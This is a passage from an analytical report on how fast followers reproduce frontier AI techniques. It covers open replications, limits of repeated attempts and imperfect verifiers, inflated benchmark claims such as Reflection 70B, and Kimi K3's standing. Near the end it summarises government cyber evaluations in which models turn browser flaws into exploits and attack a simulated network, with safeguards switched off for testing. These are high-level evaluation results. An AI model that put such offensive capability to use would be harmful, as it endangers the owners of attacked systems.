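By April 2025, followers could also learn the method from teaching material. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) lists a Chinese-language tutorial by the Datawhale community on reproducing R1-Zero and a detailed public replication by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

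### A research agent copied in a day

Hugging Face also produced one of the fastest reproductions on record. At the start of February 2025, OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes a report, but disclosed little about its scaffold. Hugging Face's *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025), dated 4 February, presented an open version after a sprint of about 24 hours.

The test was GAIA, a set of questions that require an assistant to combine several sources. One question asks which fruits in a certain painting were also on the 1949 breakfast menu of an ocean liner, which the assistant must identify from its later use in a film. On GAIA's public validation questions, OpenAI's agent scored 67.36% and the open agent scored 55.15%. The best earlier open scaffold, Microsoft's Magentic-One, had scored about 46%.

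The team could work so quickly because most of the parts already existed. It took its text browser and file reader from Magentic-One almost unchanged. It attributed most of its improvement to letting the agent write its actions as short programs, an idea other researchers had published in 2024. When the agent had to write its actions as commands in JSON format instead, the score fell to 33%.

Hugging Face's version of Deep Research probably also used OpenAI's own models. Slashdot's *Hugging Face Clones OpenAI's Deep Research In 24 Hours*, quoting Ars Technica, describes the agent as running on them through a paid service. The Decoder's *Hugging Face works to replicate OpenAI's Deep Research capabilities* attributes the result to open models instead, but Hugging Face listed a switch to open models such as R1 among its future plans, which suggests it wasn't yet using them.

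OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train the model behind Deep Research for web tasks. The copy lacked that training and a browser that could see and click on pages. Either difference could account for much of the remaining 12 points, but nobody tested them separately.

Counting from OpenAI's release also makes the spread look faster than it was. As *Agents Go Deep* notes, Google had offered a similar product since December 2024, and an open project called gpt-researcher had used an agent to do web research in 2023. OpenAI's release showed how well the approach could work, but the basic technique was already public.

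### Matching AlphaEvolve with a small open model

A case from 2026 concerns AlphaEvolve, a closed system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Language models generate programs, an automatic scorer ranks them, and the system bases its next programs on the best ones. One of its showcase problems was to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve raised the record from 2.634 to 2.635862.

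In January 2026, eight months after AlphaEvolve was announced, *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) reported matching the best known packings of 26 and 32 circles with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model small enough for a single graphics processor. By then the best known sum of radii for 26 circles had risen to 2.635983. AlphaEvolve had used two of Google's Gemini models. The new system, TTT-Discover, reproduced AlphaEvolve's result by a different method, which included training its model while it worked on the problem. On another AlphaEvolve problem, which asks for the lowest provable upper bound, TTT-Discover reached 1.50286, compared with AlphaEvolve's original 1.5053.

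Open versions closer to AlphaEvolve had appeared earlier. *ThetaEvolve* (November 2025) describes two of them, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, and credits ShinkaEvolve with a score of 2.635983 on the 26-circle problem. The technique lag was therefore at most about six months. These scores are not always directly comparable, because some programs accept overlaps of up to a millionth of a unit and AlphaEvolve accepts none. Shrinking the circles slightly removes the overlap.

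More seriously, the elaborate technique may not have been necessary. AlphaEvolve had beaten the old circle-packing record by only 0.07%, and *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) argues from nine AlphaEvolve problems that much simpler methods do about as well. If so, followers caught up partly because there was less to copy than it seemed. Copying is also easier on these problems than in most work, because a computer can score every attempt immediately and followers always know how close they are.

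### Do the leading developers publish less?

A leading developer can slow its followers by publishing later or disclosing less. Cottier estimated that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine. In 2022 he was 70% confident that the three leading language-model developers would become more closed as their models grew more valuable and more prone to misuse.

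The evidence since then mostly supports him. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual assessment that scores developers out of 100, found that the average had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 40. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute and how people use their models. The fall exaggerates the change, because the 2025 edition introduced new criteria and assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The index also covers much besides techniques. But developers are especially unwilling to share the composition of their training data, which is the detail followers most need.

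Secrecy slows small labs more than well-funded ones. OpenAI's silence about o1 delayed DeepSeek and Alibaba by a few months at most, since they had the staff and chips to look for a method themselves. Small labs mostly had to wait for DeepSeek's paper, and then needed days to reproduce the method. Their access to new techniques therefore depends less on what OpenAI publishes than on whether well-funded trailing labs keep publishing what they rediscover. If those labs became as secretive as OpenAI, small labs could get new techniques years late instead of months late, even if the trailing labs learned as fast as before.

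Unpublished advances in algorithms also improve the performance of only the developers that make them. Pilz and colleagues begin with a model in which all actors have equal access to algorithmic improvements, then point out that large developers employ many talented researchers and may keep their discoveries to themselves, which would widen their lead.

### Days, months or hardly at all

Prompts and scaffolds spread within days, or within hours if they leak. A new training method can spread almost as fast if someone has published the algorithm, open software already supports it, and the adopter will settle for a small model and a narrow task. Even individuals can adopt these techniques quickly.

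Training methods that work only at a large scale, or that a leading lab demonstrates but does not explain, take weeks or months to spread, and at first they reach only well-funded labs. AI agents may shorten these lags. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), from the company Inherent Laboratories, describes a model with 27 billion weights that directs a far larger one in repeating published experiments. For each of 310 tasks drawn from 100 papers, the agent has to recreate a missing graph by running real experiments, and a judge compares the result with the original. The company reports that the pair does meaningfully better than the larger model alone. Such an agent could spare a small lab weeks of engineering, but the lab would still need the chips for a large experiment, and the agent would have to guess at whatever the paper left out.

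Data recipes for frontier post-training and experience with running the largest jobs hardly spread except through the people who have them. Lambert sees a general lack of frontier-quality post-training recipes among open developers, especially for adapting a model to work that academic benchmarks do not cover. There may be many more such techniques that outsiders don't know about. Technique lag is measured from a public demonstration, so it leaves out any method that a leading lab uses without mentioning it. The famous reproductions are therefore a sample of the techniques that were easiest to notice and copy.

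## Spending more compute on each answer instead of using a larger model

Followers who lack a leading lab's training methods can let a smaller model compute for longer before it answers. This requires no further training, so anyone who can run the model can do it. Researchers have reported cases where a small model with enough extra compute outperformed a model hundreds of times larger. If that worked in general, followers could approach frontier performance without frontier-scale models.

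### Longer reasoning, separate attempts and guided search

A model can reason for longer before it answers, as the $14 reasoning model did, or revise an answer it has already given. It can also make several separate attempts. A verifier then picks one, or the software returns the most common answer (a majority vote).

In a guided search, a verifier evaluates partial solutions. In beam search, one common method, the model might write 16 possible first steps. The verifier keeps the best four, the model continues each of those in four different ways, and the process repeats until the model reaches an answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, notes that developers can combine these methods, but that additional compute affects each one differently.

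The best way to use the extra compute depends partly on the problem. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that repeated revision worked best on easy mathematics questions, where the first attempt is usually on the right track. A mixture of revisions and separate attempts worked better on harder questions. By choosing a method to suit each question's difficulty, the team matched the results of simple repeated attempts with as little as a quarter of the compute.

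The choice between longer reasoning and separate attempts also depends on whether the user is short of money or time. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a later version of the $14 model on MATH-500. Longer reasoning needed fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy, but separate attempts could reach it 1.6 times faster because the chips can run them simultaneously.

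### How far repeated attempts can go

Let p be the probability that one attempt solves a certain problem. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 61% chance of solving it at least once in nine attempts. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, nine attempts give less than a 1% chance, and reaching 60% takes about 916 attempts. A small model can therefore make up for a low success rate with more attempts, but it needs roughly a hundred times as many if its success rate is a hundred times lower. If the model has no chance of solving the problem, more attempts do not help.

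The formula applies to a single problem, and using a model's average score in it gives a much too optimistic result. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave an open-weight model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, up to 250 attempts at each of the 300 software problems in SWE-bench Lite. It solved 15.9% of them in one attempt. If its chance of success had been 15.9% on every problem, it would have solved 82% within ten attempts. It actually solved 56% within 250 attempts, because it had a good chance on some problems and almost none on others.

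That was still impressive, because the best system at the time, which combined the closed models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43% in one attempt.

Brown and colleagues also tested much weaker models. Gemma-2B, a Google model with 2 billion weights, solved 0.02% of a set of contest programming problems with one attempt per problem and 7.1% with 10,000. Eight older models called Pythia, with up to 12 billion weights, solved none of the problems with 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspected that these models had seen too little code in training. Repeated attempts can raise a low success rate several hundredfold, as they did for Gemma-2B, but the resulting rate may still be low.

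### Picking out the right answer

The 56% on SWE-bench Lite counts every problem for which at least one attempt passed the benchmark's own tests. This measure, pass@k, is also used by researchers as evidence of what a base model contains. A programmer facing a new bug rarely has a complete set of tests for the repair, and so would need another way to find the right attempt among 250. Even the benchmark's tests could give different results when run twice on the same repair for 11.3% of the problems.

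Even when a model finds the right answer to a mathematics problem, selection methods often fail to pick it out from the other attempts. With 100 attempts per problem, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reached the right answer at least once on 82.9% of a sample of MATH problems, and with 10,000 attempts it did so on 98.4%. Brown and colleagues tried selecting the answer by majority vote, by the score of a reward model (a model trained to rate answers), and by a combination of the two. Over the same increase in attempts, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly.

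An imperfect verifier sets a limit that more compute can't remove. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer but also accepts 10% of the wrong ones, and the user keeps making attempts until the verifier accepts one. On each attempt, the chance of a correct answer is p, and the chance of a wrong answer that gets through is 0.1 × (1 − p). The chance that the accepted answer is right is therefore:

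p / (p + 0.1 × (1 − p))

If a verifier accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones, and a model's chance of answering correctly on each attempt (p) is 0.1, the chance that an accepted answer is correct is 0.1 / 0.19, or about 53%, however many attempts the user pays for. For a model with a p of 0.001, it is about 1%. If the verifier accepted only 1% of wrong answers, these chances would rise to about 92% and 9%, so the second model's accepted answers would still usually be wrong.

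Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on two sets of short programming tasks. They used each task's original tests as the verifier, then checked the accepted programs with far more thorough tests. One accepted program, meant to return the positive numbers in a list, also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

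The weaker the model, the more often its programs that passed the tests were still wrong. Even with unlimited compute, several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, because their programs that passed the tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts.

Further attempts can even be harmful. Suppose half of a user's problems are easy, with a p of 0.9, and half are hard, with a p of 0.01. The verifier again lets through 10% of wrong answers. After one attempt at each problem, the user has accepted right answers to 45.5% of the problems and wrong answers to 5.5%. If the user keeps retrying the rest until the verifier accepts an answer to each, 54% of the accepted answers are right and 46% are wrong, so the extra attempts add 8.5 percentage points of right answers and 40.5 points of wrong ones.

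Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in practice. When they assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in that test, even if compute were free. If wrong programs did still more harm, it could be best not to use the model at all.

The tasks were simple, and a subset with particularly poor tests caused much of the problem. But the limit applies in any field where the verifier sometimes accepts a wrong answer. A program that checks every step of a formal mathematical proof avoids the limit because it never accepts a wrong answer.

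*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that the wrong outputs of stronger models pass fixed checks more often. This finding and the seemingly contrary one from Stroebl and colleagues can both be true, because a stronger model also makes fewer mistakes. If a strong model is right 70% of the time and 20% of its wrong answers pass, 8% of its accepted answers are wrong. If wrong answers from the weak model with a p of 0.1 pass half as often, 47% of its accepted answers are wrong.

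*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns that adding more AI judges can make a panel more likely to accept a wrong answer if the judges share the same blind spots. For example, if each judge has a 60% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, a majority of three judges accepts it 65% of the time, and a majority of eleven accepts it 75%.

### Small models against much larger ones

Snell and colleagues asked whether a fixed amount of compute is better spent training a larger model or running a smaller one for longer. They compared PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, with a model about 14 times its size on 500 high-school competition mathematics questions. They fine-tuned one version of the smaller model to revise its answers and trained a verifier to score individual steps. The larger model answered each question once.

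To make the comparison fair, they gave both models the same total compute for pretraining and use. A larger model costs more to pretrain, so the smaller one can spend the difference on its answers. If the larger model has M times as many weights, the smaller one can use this multiple of its normal compute per answer:

M + 3 × (M − 1) / R

R is the number of tokens the developer expects the model to generate over its lifetime, divided by the number it processed in pretraining. The 3 is there because processing a token in pretraining takes about three times as much compute as generating one.

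| Expected use (R) | Compute per answer for a model one-fourteenth the size |
|---|---|
| 0.16, much less than pretraining | 258 times normal |
| 0.79, about the same as pretraining | 63 times normal |
| 22, much more than pretraining | 16 times normal |

When expected use was low, the smaller model with extra compute generally did better on easy and medium questions. The larger model was usually better for difficult questions or heavy use. On the hardest questions, extra compute hardly improved the smaller model's answers.

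The comparison favoured the smaller model in two ways. The team sorted the questions by difficulty using 2,048 attempts at each and the known answers, but did not count the compute this took. It also gave the larger model no extra compute per answer, although a leading lab can use the same methods on its own models.

Six months later, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, tested models with as few as half a billion weights. The table gives some of their results on MATH-500 and the harder 2024 AIME. "Extra compute" means repeated attempts or a guided search with a verifier.

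| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights, extra compute | 66.2% | 16.7% |
| The same model with 512 attempts | 72.2% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights, extra compute | 75.6% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights, one answer | 71.4% | 23.3% |
| 7-billion-weight Qwen distilled from R1, one answer | 92.4% | 63.3% |
| The same distilled model, extra compute | 95.2% | 83.3% |
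| DeepSeek-R1, one answer | 97.3% | 79.8% |

The smallest Llama model in the table beat the largest, which has 405 billion weights, by less than one point on the easier test. On the AIME, the smallest solved three of the 30 problems and the largest solved seven. The smallest had solved five with less compute, although a difference of two problems could be chance. The 3-billion-weight model's results are more impressive because it beat the largest on both tests. But the largest model does not reason at length before it answers, and it was far behind the best mathematics models of early 2025.

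The verifiers that guided the small models in the study had between 1.5 and 72 billion weights, so even the smallest verifier was bigger than the 1-billion-weight model. Generating 512 answers with that model takes about 1.3 times as much compute as generating one answer of the same length with the 405-billion-weight model. If a verifier with 7 billion weights then processes all 512, the total is about ten times the compute for the larger model's single answer. The verifier also has to suit the model. Liu and colleagues found that, with two of the verifier families they tested, guided search on an 8-billion-weight Llama model did worse than a simple majority vote.

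The distilled model's AIME score is the study's best evidence that a small model can catch up with a leading one, because it slightly exceeded the score of R1, then one of the strongest models available. However, the distilled model had learned to reason from R1's outputs. Another 7-billion-weight Qwen model without this training reached only 36.7% on the AIME, even with the 72-billion-weight verifier. The distilled model scored 63.3% with a single answer, so distillation contributed more than the search.

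Extra compute also helped weak models more than strong ones. On MATH-500, it raised the 1-billion-weight Llama model's score from 26.0% to 66.2%, but a 72-billion-weight Qwen model's score only from 83.8% to 91.8%. The stronger model had less room to improve. This pattern would help followers catch up on tasks the leaders have nearly mastered, but it is only weak evidence about the difficult tasks on which frontier models still lead.

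### Results from 2026

Small models have improved a great deal since these experiments, but they still fall behind on harder work. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested agents that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. In one attempt per task, Tmax-9B solved 55.1% of an easier set and 31.5% of a harder set, while Qwen3.5-9B solved 42.0% and 21.6%. Both small models repeated steps, disobeyed instructions and failed to check their work properly more often than GLM-5.2, a frontier model. Weak checking is a particular handicap for repeated attempts because, outside a benchmark, there may be no tests to show which attempt succeeded, and the agent has to judge for itself.

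Small models can still compete with moderately larger ones by making several attempts at a problem. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) reports that eight attempts from a smaller model can match or beat one attempt from a 32-billion-weight coding model, while taking less time and energy. This helps a follower with limited memory. But a 32-billion-weight model is far smaller than the strongest open-weight models, so the result is not evidence that repeated attempts can reach the frontier.

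The best recent result for a small model comes from TTT-Discover on circle packing, a problem with a very reliable verifier. The system also trained its model during the search, so repeated attempts alone do not explain the result.

The limits that researchers found in 2024 therefore still seem to hold. Extra compute can replace a larger model when the small one already has a reasonable chance of success and a reliable verifier is available. It works much less well when the problem is too hard for the small model or the answer is difficult to check.

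### Johan Land's system

A follower can also spend extra compute on a frontier model by paying to use it through the developer's service, which avoids the weaknesses of small models. In one of the best-known successes by an individual using this approach, Johan Land, an independent researcher, took first place on the verified leaderboard of ARC-AGI-2 on 3 February 2026 with a score of 72.9%.

Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle contains a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, and gets two guesses. The rule is hard to work out from so few examples, and several rules may fit them.

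The system in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) used only closed frontier models. It attempted each puzzle up to 29 times, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for 21 attempts, Google's Gemini 3 Preview for seven and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for one. In some attempts the model worked from a text version of the grids, in some it worked from an image, and in others it wrote a program to carry out the rule. If the first eight attempts largely agreed, the system skipped the rest. Three more runs of GPT-5.2 then read the reasoning behind all the attempts, and each chose its top two answers. The system gave two points to a first choice and one to a second, and submitted the two answers with the most points.

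The variety mattered because the most common answer to a hard puzzle is often wrong. In one case, 12 attempts agreed on one wrong grid and eight on another, while a single attempt was right. The judges included the right answer in their two guesses. Of the 167 grids in the public version of the test, this kind of judging solved seven more than a majority vote would have.

However, even a frontier model was an imperfect judge. At least one attempt was correct on 86% of the public grids, but the system solved only 77%, missing 17 grids for which it had already produced the right answer.

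On the same leaderboard, GPT-5.2, one of the models Land's system used, scored 52.9% on its own at its highest reasoning setting, at $1.90 per puzzle. Land's system scored 20 points more at $38.99 per puzzle, about 20 times the cost. Land thinks that failed requests to OpenAI's service inflated the official cost. His own run on the public puzzles cost $19.69 per puzzle and scored 76.1%. Each score comes from a single run, so another run might score somewhat higher or lower.

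Nine days after Land's official result, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%. An earlier preview of Deep Think had scored 45.1% at $77.16 per puzzle, so Google was also willing to spend heavily on each answer. Land expected systems like his to lose some of their advantage over the best single model as the underlying models improved.

His result is good evidence that one person can briefly outperform the leading labs' public products without training a model, but it is not evidence that small or open-weight models can do the same. His system also depended on services he did not control. On the public test, 84% of its requests to GPT-5.2 failed because of usage limits, timeouts and server errors. In the official run, a privacy setting at OpenAI prevented the model from testing and correcting its programs as it worked.

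### One demonstration or a million answers

Brown and colleagues' 2024 prices for SWE-bench Lite allow a comparison between the cost of one problem and the cost of a million. The figures for 250 attempts are estimates based on the price per attempt for five attempts.

| Model and attempts | Problems solved | Cost per problem tried | Cost per problem solved | Cost of trying a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
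| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, 1 attempt | 15.9% | $0.007 | $0.05 | $7,200 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, 5 attempts | 29.6% | $0.036 | $0.12 | $36,000 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, 250 attempts | 56% | $1.80 | $3.21 | $1.8 million |
| GPT-4o, 1 attempt | 24.0% | $0.13 | $0.54 | $130,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1 attempt | 26.7% | $0.17 | $0.64 | $170,000 |

Five attempts with the cheaper model were better value than one attempt with either closed model. With 250 attempts, the cheaper model solved about twice as many problems as Claude did in one attempt, but each solution cost five times as much. All these figures assume that the benchmark's tests are available for free to identify a successful repair. If a person had to read 250 proposed repairs instead, the labour would cost far more than the compute.

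A single demonstration costs less than $2 with even the most expensive of these options, and Land's system costs about $39 per puzzle. His official run of 120 puzzles cost about $4,700, which an individual could pay. None of that spending would count towards a training-compute threshold. At the same prices per puzzle, a million puzzles would cost $39 million with Land's system and $1.9 million with GPT-5.2 alone.

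Snell and colleagues' calculation also changes for a follower who downloads a model instead of training one. A developer who trains a smaller model saves money on pretraining and can spend it on longer answers. The follower has no such savings, because they pay nothing for pretraining whatever the model's size. If both models can be downloaded, the smaller one can use only 14 times its normal compute before it costs as much to run as one 14 times larger. That is even less than the 16 times in the table's heavy-use case, in which the larger model was usually better on difficult questions.

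The follower's main reason to choose the smaller model is then memory. A 32-billion-weight model can make its attempts one after another on a single large chip, while Kimi K3 needs at least 18 such chips to produce even one answer. A small model may therefore suit someone who needs only a few answers and can wait for them. A company with many customers would need more chips for every extra attempt, and could soon be better off running the larger model.

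## Checking claims that an open model matches the frontier

Much of the evidence that enhanced models come close to the frontier consists of announcements. A developer releases an open-weight model, prints its scores beside those of the leading closed models and claims a match. The claim can mean at least four things:

1. The model does as well as a leading model on one benchmark.
2. It does as well on average across a collection of benchmarks.
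3. Users like its answers as much.
4. It does as well on new tasks in many fields.

The argument from cheap enhancements depends on the fourth meaning, which is the hardest to test. A model can match another in the other three ways and still be much weaker. If one model scores 90% in programming and 50% in mathematics, and another scores 70% in both, their averages are equal, but a mathematician should not treat them as interchangeable. Users may also rate a weaker model highly because of its style, as crowd workers did with the ChatGPT imitations of 2023.

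### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B and called it "the world's top open-source model". It was the kind of cheap enhancement this report discusses. Shumer said he had fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1-70B to check its reasoning before answering, using synthetic data from another start-up, Glaive. He reported scores of 99.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and 79.7% on the harder MATH benchmark.

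By 9 September, about four days after the claim, outside testers had failed to reproduce the scores, according to an update to VentureBeat's *Meet the new most powerful open source AI model in the world* (2024). Techzine's *Reflection 70B benchmarks were false* reported that the testing company Artificial Analysis found the model performed about as well as the older Llama 3 70B and significantly worse than Llama 3.1 70B. If so, the fine-tuning had made the model worse. Shumer blamed a faulty upload, but Artificial Analysis could not reproduce his results through his private service either.

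A month later Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, published the weights, training data and test code. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post mortem report* (2024) reports his explanation that a bug in the test code had inflated some scores. His corrected figures were 95.2% on GSM8K and 70.8% on MATH. Shumer conceded that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported", as quoted in The Decoder's *World's best open source model falls short of promised performance* (2024).

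Even the corrected scores are doubtful. Chaudhary reported 87.6% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, while Hugging Face's *Adding Evaluation Results* shows a public leaderboard score of 59.9% for the re-released weights. The leaderboard used a different test procedure, and its score of exactly zero on the hardest MATH problems probably means the software failed to recognise the model's answers. Some users also suspected that the private service had been passing their questions to Claude, which Chaudhary denied.

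### Gains that shrink when someone repeats the test

A developer can overstate a model's ability by testing it once on a small benchmark, even if the test has no bugs. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines which of the likely next tokens a model picks. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points.

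In their standardised tests, the smallest model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 averaged 28.7% on the 2024 AIME, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The difference between two single runs of that same model therefore has a standard deviation of:

√2 × 4.8 ≈ 6.8 points, or about two problems

Two runs of an unchanged model will differ by at least that much about a third of the time. Averaging ten runs for each model reduces this difference to about 2.1 points. By this standard, the $14 reasoning model's improvement from 8 problems to 15 is much too large to be luck, but its improvement from 15 to 17 could be.

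Scores also depend on the hardware and software used for testing. One model's score varied by up to 8 points between computer clusters, and another's was 22.2% with one testing program and 17.7% with another. Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under the same conditions, running each one ten times on the AIME. The table shows some of the averages.

| Model | Enhancement | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
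|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | None (starting model) | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS1 | Reinforcement learning | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 37.0% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None (starting model) | 12.3% | 7.3% |
| s1.1, a smaller relative of the $14 model | Fine-tuning on R1's reasoning | 19.0% | 21.0% |
| OpenThinker | Fine-tuning on R1's reasoning | 30.5% | 26.0% |

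The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15%, but the retest found no significant gain. Of the retested models made by applying reinforcement learning to small models distilled from R1, only DeepScaleR improved clearly across the benchmarks. Reinforcement learning did help models that had not been distilled from R1, but usually less than the developer's own fine-tuning did.

Fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning held up best, but even with this method, a developer's choice of benchmarks could mislead. OpenThinker2 scored far higher than its predecessor, OpenThinker, on both AIME exams, but lower on benchmarks that its developers had left out of their announcement. On OlympiadBench, for example, it scored 46.9%, compared with OpenThinker's 55.6%.

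### Test questions in the training data

Running a test many times does not help if the model has already seen the questions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models only the first part of each problem. Given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly as it appears in MATH-500, asking when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and answered it correctly.

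Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the specialised version, reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the unfinished problems. Llama 3.1-8B did so for 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test from May 2025, after the Qwen model's release, Qwen completed no problems exactly and answered 2% correctly. It completed six of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, but none from the 2025 AIME.

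Being good at mathematics does not help a model guess the exact wording of a question, so this is strong evidence that Qwen's training data contained many of the MATH-500 problems. That may also explain why random rewards had improved Qwen's scores. Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data and repeated the training on them. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, while random rewards produced no reliable gain.

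They conclude that memorised problems caused the earlier gains. That is slightly too strong, because long arithmetic is a different skill from competition mathematics, and random rewards have also helped some models outside the Qwen family. Some of the apparent gain also came from the model getting used to Qwen's official chat format, which had lowered the untrained model's score.

MATH-500 is therefore a poor basis for claiming that a Qwen-based model matches the frontier. Closed models may have memorised test questions too, so contamination can bias a comparison in favour of either model.

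### What Moonshot claimed for Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has a much stronger claim to matching the frontier than Reflection 70B did. But Moonshot is a well-funded trailing lab that built its own model instead of cheaply improving someone else's, so even a complete match with the frontier would not show that a small lab could do the same.

When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it said the model performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5 and "substantially outperformed" Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, compared with $50 for Fable.

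Moonshot published results for K3 on 35 benchmarks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) found that K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot's own results therefore support its claim about Opus, but K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on barely more than half of the benchmarks and lost to Fable 5 on most of them.

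Moonshot also chose the tests. Twelve of the 35 measured agent work and another twelve measured the interpretation of images. None covered long documents, cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and scaling01 found no serious test of mathematics. Early results from other testers give a different answer for each meaning of "matches":

| Meaning | Early evidence on Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| Equal on one benchmark | Level with Fable 5 at writing efficient code for AI chips |
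| Equal on average | Third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Preferred by users | First in an arena where people compare web pages that models have built |
| Equal on new tasks in many fields | Behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on the difficult problems of FrontierMath |

The result in the second row depends on how the average is calculated. Agent work and short programming tasks make up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index, and K3 is good at both. The Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI instead estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so success on a hard benchmark counts for more. Using the few results available, scaling01 estimated that K3 would score 155.5 on this index, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. Fable 5 scored 160. An outsider made this estimate within days of the launch, so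 it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that K3 was close to the leading models but still behind them.

### What two governments found

*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026), covers a field that Moonshot had left out. The first test, ExploitBench, contains 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. The model is given each flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. It gets credit for each stage, from triggering a crash to full code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

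The second test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table includes GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for cyber work before K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the leading models' average score on ExploitBench.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
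|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws leading to full code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven of ten. With only ten attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Still, one success shows that K3 can sometimes attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once given initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders and was built with a route through it, so a real one would usually be harder to attack.

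These results make it hard to claim that K3 matched the frontier in general, but they cover only cyber skills. UK AISI and CAISI called them preliminary, and the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests they could run. The two agencies also switched off the safeguards around the American models to measure the models' full ability, so ordinary customers get less help with an attack than the table suggests. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting an attack.

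The size of the gap also depends on which closed model represents the frontier. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone paid to break into systems to find their weaknesses), cites earlier ExploitBench results in which GPT-5.5 achieved full control on one or two of the 41 flaws and Claude Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model, did so on 16 to 18. If the test conditions were similar, K3's score of zero was close to that of GPT-5.5, a leading commercial model released a few months earlier.

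The Decoder suggests that K3 may be weak at cyberattacks because it learned from Claude's outputs, which contain little about cyberattacks since Anthropic blocks such requests. This is conjecture, and Moonshot may instead have put less effort into that capability.

### AISLE's small models and the Mythos flaws

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted access to it because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. Within days Stanislav Fort, chief scientist of the security company AISLE, reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models could recover much of the same analysis. He tested eight models, most of them open-weight, on a flaw that Mythos had found in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight identified it, including one that uses only 3.6 billion weights per token and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

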